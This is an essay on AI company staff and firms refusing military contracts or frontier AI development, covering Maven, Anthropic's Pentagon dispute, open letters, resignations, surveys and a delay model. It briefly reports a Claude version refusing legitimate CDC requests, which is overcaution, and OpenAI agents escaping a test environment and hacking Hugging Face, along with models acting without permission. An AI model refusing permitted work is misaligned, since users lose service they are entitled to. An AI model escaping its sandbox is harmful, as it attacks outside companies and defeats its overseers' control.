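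The 4,000 or so employees who eventually signed made up only about 5 per cent of the workforce of Google's parent company. They still won, probably because Google had little to lose by agreeing. Maven was a small contract, and the company was competing hard for researchers and did not want months of bad publicity. Google's managers had shown no sign of wanting to leave the project before the protest, so this is one of the clearest cases of a refusal changing what an employer did.

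The military continued Maven. Google worked on it until its contract ended, other companies took on more of the work, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, later took over much of it. By 2026, Palantir's Maven Smart System was an important military platform, and Anthropic's Claude was one of the models running on it.

### How Google's pledge ended

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. Google's principles did not clearly forbid this, because a cloud service is not itself a weapon, even if the customer uses it for military purposes. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, one of them in an executive's office. Google dismissed 28 people within days and, by the protesters' count, about 50 in all. The company said they had disrupted other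 people's work. The dismissals must have made staff more careful about signing letters as well as holding sit-ins, though signing a letter is less risky.

The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders had obtained an assurance that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. By August 2024, according to TIME, the signatories had received no meaningful reply.

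In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and another executive explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Hassabis had said in 2019 that AI researchers should vote with their feet, and some of his own staff did so soon after the 2025 change.

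The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Google's staff had won a public promise in 2018 but no say in whether the company kept it, and by 2025 many of them had presumably left. Google's reasons for making the promise had also weakened. Competitors were taking military contracts without obvious trouble hiring, and the government had become a more important customer for AI.

### Anthropic's two limits

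Anthropic never objected to military work as such. In July 2025 it received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and says that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

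The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, mostly from uncontested facts. Anthropic had given the military more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of stopping it.

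In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. This objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that Congress had written the law before AI made much more intrusive monitoring possible, so a lawful use might still be dangerous.

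On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that many of his other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security, rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

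Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it affected customers only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

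Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the agreement it had put at risk. Any other company considering similar limits would have noticed.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism, denied it a proper chance to respond, and misused the supply chain law. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying they were "very close". The email was hard to reconcile with his warning two days earlier that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat.

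Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms for Claude and choose another supplier. The ruling therefore protects a company's right to refuse without further punishment, but not its business with the government.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models" shutting down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

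The evidence in San Francisco suggests the majority's worry is exaggerated but not baseless. Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model it had already delivered. But a model can refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

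On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because the full court has reversed several panels that sided with the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on federal agencies using Anthropic's products and the order to contractors.

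### Who took Anthropic's place

Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told employees on 26 February that the company would seek the same two limits as Anthropic. The next day, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement. OpenAI accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

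He had a point about the wording, because a limit defined by existing law allows whatever that law allows, and Anthropic had objected that the law was out of date. OpenAI soon added more explicit language about surveillance. It also planned to run the models itself, with its own technical safeguards, whereas Anthropic could not observe how the military used Claude. It isn't obvious which arrangement would restrain the Pentagon more. At least one senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over how the company had reached the agreement.

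In September, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" before the dispute, and called this a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and said that Palantir's Maven system had switched months earlier. He also said that Maven's users preferred OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster. Michael was defending his own decision, so his account is weak evidence of the models' quality, but there is little doubt that the switch took place.

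Anthropic had supplied the model that the Pentagon's classified systems relied on, but several competitors could do the same work, so its refusal covered only a small share of the companies able to do it. The government also gave itself six months to keep using Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with a handover, so the armed forces probably never had to do without a model.

The government was less willing to cut itself off from Anthropic where the company had a clear lead. In April the company revealed Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and within weeks of the ban officials began discussing how to use it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had started deploying it.

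It is not known whether the Pentagon has used any of the replacement models for the two purposes that Anthropic ruled out. If it hasn't, because the models are still too unreliable or because OpenAI's limits work, then Anthropic has lost a good deal by refusing, though there has been nothing yet for its refusal to prevent.

### Why the companies did not hold together

Employees of competing laboratories signed open letters supporting Anthropic before the deadline, according to Fortune. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in the Washington appeals court, "in their personal capacities", even though their own employers wanted to do business with the customer Anthropic was opposing.

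If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them or use weaker models. But each company could gain a customer by accepting his terms while Anthropic refused. Companies therefore face the same free-rider problem as individual researchers, and competitors who jointly refuse to serve a customer may also break antitrust law. Employees can sign a joint letter much more easily, but for it to be effective, they would have to be willing to stop work if their employers ignored it.

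Google's staff tried persuasion. Alex Turner, who was a research scientist at DeepMind, describes his efforts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He discussed the matter over lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a brief supporting Anthropic. He also proposed a framework that he says nobody evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in. Turner writes as an opponent of the deal, and his former managers might tell the story differently. Google signed despite Dean's public support for Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

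### Resignations and a union at DeepMind

Turner eventually resigned, as did Sofia Liguori, a research engineer whose departure Biddle reported in October in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). The BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes and Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Nobody has reported that Google changed or delayed any military work as a result.

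Other DeepMind staff in London have chosen to stay and form a union. About 300 were reportedly seeking union representation in spring 2025. On 12 November 2026, after talks with the company failed, two unions applied to Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would bind the company. About 1,000 people would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official complained that management had treated the talks as "box-ticking", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

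Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number at 1,200. When she wrote on 1 December, she expected a vote soon. The organisers told her that concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza had prompted much of the campaign. They want a collective agreement that lets staff refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology for automated killing or for surveillance.

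A right to refuse projects under a collective agreement would correct the main weakness of what Google's staff won in 2018, which was that management could delete its AI principles without negotiating. Employees could also refuse a project without giving up their salaries. However, Google could assign the work to a colleague who doesn't object, or to an office outside Britain. The right would slow a project only if a large share of the people with the necessary skills used it, so it might do more to ease employees' consciences than to protect the people targeted by the weapons.

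### What staff and employers can each do

When an AI company refuses a military use of its models, the decision immediately binds everyone who works there, including those who disagree. The company owns the models, so it can write limits into a contract or decline to sell. Staff, who own nothing the military wants to buy, can withhold their labour, warn the public or make recruitment harder, but each of these works only if it persuades the company or damages it enough to change its decision.

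However, a government can retaliate more easily against a company than against its employees. It can cancel the company's contracts, frighten its customers and tie it up in court for months. It has fewer ways to punish thousands of employees, though their employer can dismiss them. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its models, but he could hardly have made its engineers stay and improve them. If the government did compel a company, a staff walkout might be the only way left to refuse, and it would matter more for future models than for existing ones.

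Secrecy weakens both a company's limits on military use and its employees' ability to refuse. Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to respect its two limits. Employees usually know even less than their company does about how a customer uses a model, and they cannot refuse work they don't know they are doing. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

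The two kinds of refusal work best together. Anthropic's managers could expect many of their staff to approve when they turned down the Pentagon, and might have lost some of them if they had given in. Google's managers signed despite opposition from some of their staff. In 2018 they had judged that losing researchers would hurt the company more than losing a contract, but by 2026 they evidently no longer thought so.

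### What AI professionals say about military work

Surveys suggest that few AI professionals reject all military work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* draws on an autumn 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These researchers objected to autonomous weapons but not to logistics. At about the same time, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States, most of whom were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon projects.

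RAND, an American research organisation, published a larger survey of software engineers in 2022. Engineers at large Silicon Valley companies were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but about a third were uncomfortable with lethal ones. In 2026 Anthropic accepted most military work but rejected fully autonomous killing, a position close to what many in the profession had already said they wanted.

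All of these surveys predate ChatGPT, and the researchers who answered in 2019 were mostly considering hypothetical contracts. Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of frontier company staff on military work since the Anthropic dispute. The open letters are a poor substitute because only people who agree with them sign.

More than 4,000 Google employees signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. The 31 per cent who spoke of resigning over autonomous weapons in the 2019 survey may therefore have overstated their resolve. The comparison is unfair to the signatories, since Maven was not an autonomous weapon and Google gave way before most of them had to decide whether to resign. But a manager who has watched several of these protests will probably discount a threat of mass resignation.

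### The case for taking the contracts

Supporters of military AI work, like supporters of Japan's defence grants, argue that it is needed for deterrence, because Russia and China will use AI in their armed forces whatever engineers in California or London decide. Amodei accepts this argument, which is why Anthropic sought military work. The argument is strong for using AI to analyse intelligence or defend against missiles and cyberattacks. It gives much less support to mass surveillance of Americans, which would not deter anybody abroad. For autonomous weapons, the argument depends on whether they work, because a weapon that attacks the wrong people is a poor deterrent.

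Supporters of military contracts also argue that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how a country defends itself. When Microsoft employees objected to a contract for army headsets in 2019, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected. Hegseth made the argument more aggressively, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

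This is a serious objection to refusal by staff as well as by employers. Neither voters nor colleagues chose the 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter to represent them. But declining to sell something for a particular use is not a veto when the buyer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. It would be closer to a veto if only one company had an adequate model. Democratic control is also a reason for Congress to decide what the military may do with AI. Under "all lawful uses", the executive alone decides on uses that the law does not address, and this gap worried Anthropic.

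A third argument is that somebody less careful will take the contract. Google's departure from Maven did not make the system more restrained, and an engineer who worries about civilian casualties may be especially well suited to reducing how often the software mistakes a family car for a military vehicle. A careful company that takes the contract can also set conditions, as Anthropic did from 2024. The Pentagon accepted its two limits for more than a year.

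But a company can use this argument to justify accepting almost any terms. Once the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses", Anthropic could have stayed only by giving up the conditions that made its presence valuable. Staff who want to restrain military AI from within face the same choice on a smaller scale. They have some influence while their employer needs them and is still deciding what to sign, but most learn of a contract only after it is signed, when they have much less.

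## Refusing to build more powerful AI

Other AI company staff object to their employer's main product because they fear that more capable AI could kill everyone. Since 2023 many researchers have voiced this fear in public, and thousands have signed statements in favor of a pause, a ban or slower development. None of the three main statements required signatories to give up any work. Those who did give something up mostly acted alone, and some were soon building AI elsewhere.

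### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names at the launch, including the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that pranksters had gained access to the list early and added a few false names.

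Hardly any signatories of the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4, so most had nothing to give up, like the cosmologists who refused missile defence money. No leading company paused. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had founded xAI that same month, and the company released its first model in November.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei still thinks the pause would have been pointless. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the dangers of AI on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable objection if a pause is for technical research. But the signatories also wanted time for regulators to catch up, and regulators could have used six months however primitive the models were.

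The institute's second statement, published in October 2025, was shorter and asked for more. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, according to the Future of Life Institute. Almost 65,000 people signed within weeks. According to the institute's newsletter, they included eight Nobel laureates, the political strategist Steve Bannon and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

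The signatories did not specify who should impose the prohibition or decide when scientists had reached a consensus. In practice, only governments could impose it, and no government with a leading AI industry has done so. An OpenAI researcher could sign the statement and keep training models without breaking a promise.

The third text, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a letter from employees of frontier AI companies. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees published their letter a week later. It had 1,134 signatories at first, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026),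 and Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it.

Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that no company or country dared to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

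OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which they could do without changing their plans. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the signatories were "softpedaling" a danger that some experts think more likely than not to destroy civilisation. He wrote that a bridge would close at once if engineers disagreed about it in this way. Mowshowitz answers, probably correctly, that the letter had to be ambiguous to attract so many prominent people.

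The letter is also the best available measure of how many insiders might join a refusal. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided the early signatures by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. He got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google and DeepMind. Senior researchers signed at higher rates, and the headcounts include sales staff and lawyers. Still, about 96 per cent of the staff did not sign, even though their employers supported the request. A pledge to stop work would presumably have attracted fewer signatures.

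Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A conditional pledge is meant for this situation. The signatories could have written one for themselves, but they asked the government to organise the restraint.

### What AI researchers think about slowing down

Surveys are a better guide to opinion than signatures, although the main ones predate the events of 2026. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts got answers from 738 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). When the question was specifically about such an outcome resulting from people losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was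 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The two questions went to different people, but the gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

AI Impacts repeated the exercise in 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six leading venues, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. One question asked what pace of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace, including only 5 per cent who wanted a much slower one, while 27 per cent chose the current pace and 38 per cent a faster one.

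In a 2025 survey of 111 AI professionals, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That same year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and about 70 per cent rejected the idea of halting research on human-level AI until people could fully control it. On these figures, most AI researchers take the danger seriously but would not stop the research, which makes a field-wide refusal norm very unlikely.

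Opinion inside the companies may differ. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He is well placed to know, but his colleagues may not be typical, since Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI.

### What the people who left gave up

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise companies while he worked for one. He was 75 and had been at Google for ten years, so he was giving up only the last part of his career. He said that Google had behaved responsibly. His warnings drew wide attention, but Google did not slow down. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have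 done his work if he hadn't.

A year later Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led the team set up to control future superhuman AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, which it had promised a fifth of its computing power, within days of the resignations. Both men stayed in the industry. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, and Sutskever founded a company to build superintelligence safely.

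Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that spring, risked more. Under the company's exit papers, departing staff would lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. He refused to sign, although he expected his family to lose about 85 per cent of its wealth. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI withdrew them, and he kept the shares.

This is the clearest concession that the OpenAI departures won, and it concerned what former staff could say rather than what the company built. *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that in the "right to warn" letter that June, former employees complained that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. *The Open Letter*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, dismissed their letter as a worry about "a piece of paper they signed"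 and said they should have described the dangers of AI instead. But staff who could lose most of their savings by describing a danger had good reason to deal with the agreement they had signed first.

In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month and demanded that the company stop. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet protested outside Google DeepMind, and both ended their strikes within three weeks. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would halt work on frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Neither company agreed. The strikers risked their health, but they did not work for the companies, so they had no labour to withhold.

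The most widely noticed resignation was Jacob Coxon's, on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and ended by urging other laboratory researchers to "call for different conditions". He left the industry altogether, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

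Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. His evidence therefore concerned his colleagues' beliefs more than particular misconduct.

His colleagues then confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan clearly on track to prevent it. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks his colleagues' confirmation is why Coxon's post reached 169 million views in five days, 28 times as many as Leike's. Mrinank Sharma's similar warning, when he resigned from Anthropic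 in February, got about a million.

### What changed after September 2026

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and he soon told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In the essay, he said companies must improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, but not to any particular pace. Paddo concluded at the time that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

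That verdict now looks too harsh. By November, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators, and Amodei was proposing a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also disclosed a training delay at the company (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Coxon may not have caused much of this. Amodei says he changed his mind because of the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, both of which came before the resignation. An essay with a three-step plan also probably took more than four days to prepare. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training to investigate incidents in which their models had acted without permission. These incidents therefore stopped more work at the leading companies than any refusal did. They still did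 not stop much, and on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Coxon may have had more influence outside the companies. Campaigners called a public walkout for 20 October to demand a freeze on AI, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* used Hubinger's estimate to recruit for it.

### What keeps people in their jobs

Most employees who are afraid of what they are building don't quit. Pay is the obvious reason, and shares probably matter more than salary. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any shares, and in September 2026 the company was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Someone who leaves just before her shares vest may lose more than she could earn in many years elsewhere.

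Foreign staff who quit can also lose the right to live in the United States. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled employees, normally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor. For someone who specializes in training large models, the most likely sponsor is another AI company.

Confidentiality terms also make it harder for objectors to find each other. An employee who isn't allowed to describe a worrying result outside her team can't easily learn how many people elsewhere share her concern. The July 2026 letter probably helped, since it gave every signatory the names of more than a thousand others.

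The strongest pressure to keep building more powerful AI may be the sincere belief that someone less responsible will otherwise build it first. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think they must get there first because "no one else will act responsibly". Marks likewise said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A raise or a visa gives someone a reason to put up with work she thinks is wrong, but belief in a race makes that work seem like a duty and quitting seem selfish. Coxon thought some of the fear of OpenAI and of China was excessive, but it would have to be very excessive before it stopped being a reason to keep building.

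### Whether to leave or stay

The case for leaving an AI company, or never joining one, is that few people can train frontier models, and those who stay improve the models and lend the company their reputations. The usual reply is that if the worried people leave, the people who aren't worried will make all the decisions. Amodei made a broader version of this reply in his November essay. He wrote that the danger depends on how developers build AI, and that since many companies can build it, careful people should be among those who do.

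OpenAI's history supports the reply less than it first seems to. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working there on the safety of human-level AI had left, and two years later the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. But Leike said his team had struggled for computing power before he resigned, so staying had not given him much influence. Anthropic, which hired Leike and many others like him, has had similar incidents, though Amodei calls them less severe. OpenAI also still had worried employees, about 350 of whom signed the letter of July 2026.

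Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2026 it was one of the leading AI companies. He argues that it has made its competitors safer. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down, and he says they then "become much more interested" in the practice. This is plausible, although he has an interest in believing it. His argument supports being selective about employers more than refusing to work for any AI company, because a company can copy a competitor's safety practice to win a recruit but has little to offer someone who objects to the product.

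Careful staff have not always been able to hold their employer to its promises. Anthropic once pledged to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, but has since removed the pledge, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Amodei still writes that the company would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely, but outsiders cannot know what would convince him.

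Resignations have rarely slowed AI companies, mainly because so few people leave the field. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind today's language models, left DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026. DeepMind was losing people to competitors but still hiring about two researchers and engineers for each one who left, down from about 12 in 2023, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, a few resignations on principle make no visible difference to a company's capacity.

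The argument for staying is strongest for safety researchers, because when one of them leaves, the company becomes less cautious but loses hardly any of its ability to build more powerful models. It loses more of that ability when the person leaving worked on pretraining, as Coxon did. Yet several of the best-known people to resign over catastrophic risk, including Leike and Sharma, worked on safety, so their departures would have done little to slow their companies down.

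Coxon's case also suggests that resigning and staying can support each other. His resignation got people's attention, and the public would probably have heard much less if he had stayed too. Hubinger and Marks could confirm what he said because they still worked at the company, so the company couldn't call all three former employees with a grievance.

### When safety research makes a better product

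This advice assumes that researchers can tell safety work from work that makes AI more powerful. The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how hard this is. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, Leike and Paul Christiano, published a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write as a formula. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person about 900 pairs of short clips and asking which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip.

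The method has three steps for a language model. First, people compare answers in pairs and pick the better one. Second, programmers train a separate "reward model" to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 73 per cent if A's is one point higher. Third, the programmers adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

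In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a GPT-3 model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The new model also made things up less often and, when told to be respectful, produced less toxic text. It was safer in the ordinary sense and far more pleasant to use. OpenAI used the same method to make ChatGPT, which it released that November, and its success set off the commercial race that many safety researchers now want to slow.

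Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had still been worthwhile, because safety researchers needed to try the simplest method before they could study its failures, and because companies would soon have found something similar. The second claim is hard to test but probably true, since any company selling a chatbot would want it to follow instructions. Even so, a researcher in 2017 who had promised to do only safety work could have kept her promise and still helped create the most commercially important AI product of the following years.

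Safety and capability research still overlap. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny any inherent conflict between the two, because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. When they don't, the consequences can be worse. Both companies also hope that stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe. If they are right, almost any improvement counts as safety research, so scientists can't use that label to decide which work to refuse.

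### What a workable line would forbid

Scientists could instead refuse to take particular actions, whatever their purpose. The 2023 open letter called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but nobody knows exactly how powerful a model will be before training it. A limit on the amount of computing used for training would be easier to check, because developers plan that amount in advance. The European Union already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to decide which models get extra scrutiny. However, researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing, so a fixed limit would allow steadily more powerful models.

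A pledge could also cover those discoveries. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder". He could stop looking for them, or keep them to himself, as Leo Szilard wanted physicists to do with fission. His employer would soon notice if he stopped looking, and if he kept an improvement secret, a colleague might find it a month later.

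Superintelligence, the subject of the 2025 statement, is so distant that an engineer can't tell which of the many steps towards it to refuse. The 2026 signatories worried more about AI that builds its successors, which is closer to the danger they fear. But by June Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to Axios, so a pledge against any use of AI in AI development would have meant stopping nearly all of it.

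The most practical promise for staff to make is probably not to start or improve any training run above a stated size until outside evaluators have confirmed that agreed safeguards are in place. Staff could keep testing, securing and studying existing models, and even making them more pleasant to use, so the RLHF problem would remain. But each of them would know whether a run was above the limit and whether the evaluators had approved it. If Anthropic's new evaluators publish their findings, outsiders could know too.

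Staff would still have to agree on what the evaluators should require. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo co-founded, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and for many years of slower progress, under an agreement with China if possible. Honest evaluators would withhold approval for years if Lifland is right, but might give it fairly soon if Amodei is. A vague pledge could attract supporters of both views, as the July letter did, and they would discover how much they disagreed only when their employer was ready to start the next run.

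## How much delay a partial refusal can buy

Researchers who refuse to build more powerful AI might give alignment work more time even if most of their colleagues carry on. On simple assumptions, a refusal by 30 per cent of researchers delays a ten-year programme by between a few weeks and more than four years. The length of the delay depends mainly on how easily other people, or machines, can do the work of those who refuse.

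### A simple model

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that a research programme would take ten years if everyone took part, and that its speed is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers. Four times as many researchers would then work only twice as fast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give two reasons why each extra researcher adds less: researchers may duplicate one another's work, and some of the most valuable work is hard to divide.

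If 30 per cent refuse and nobody replaces them, the speed falls to the square root of 0.7, or about 84 per cent, and the programme takes 12 years. If the employer replaces 80 per cent of the refusers with people who are 90 per cent as productive, the programme takes 10.4 years, which removes more than three-quarters of the delay. But if speed is proportional to the number of researchers, losing 30 per cent of them makes the programme take 14.3 years.

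The model treats researchers as interchangeable, which they are not. If most of the people who know how to manage a very large training run refuse, the delay will be longer, at least until others learn how.

### What the exponent might be

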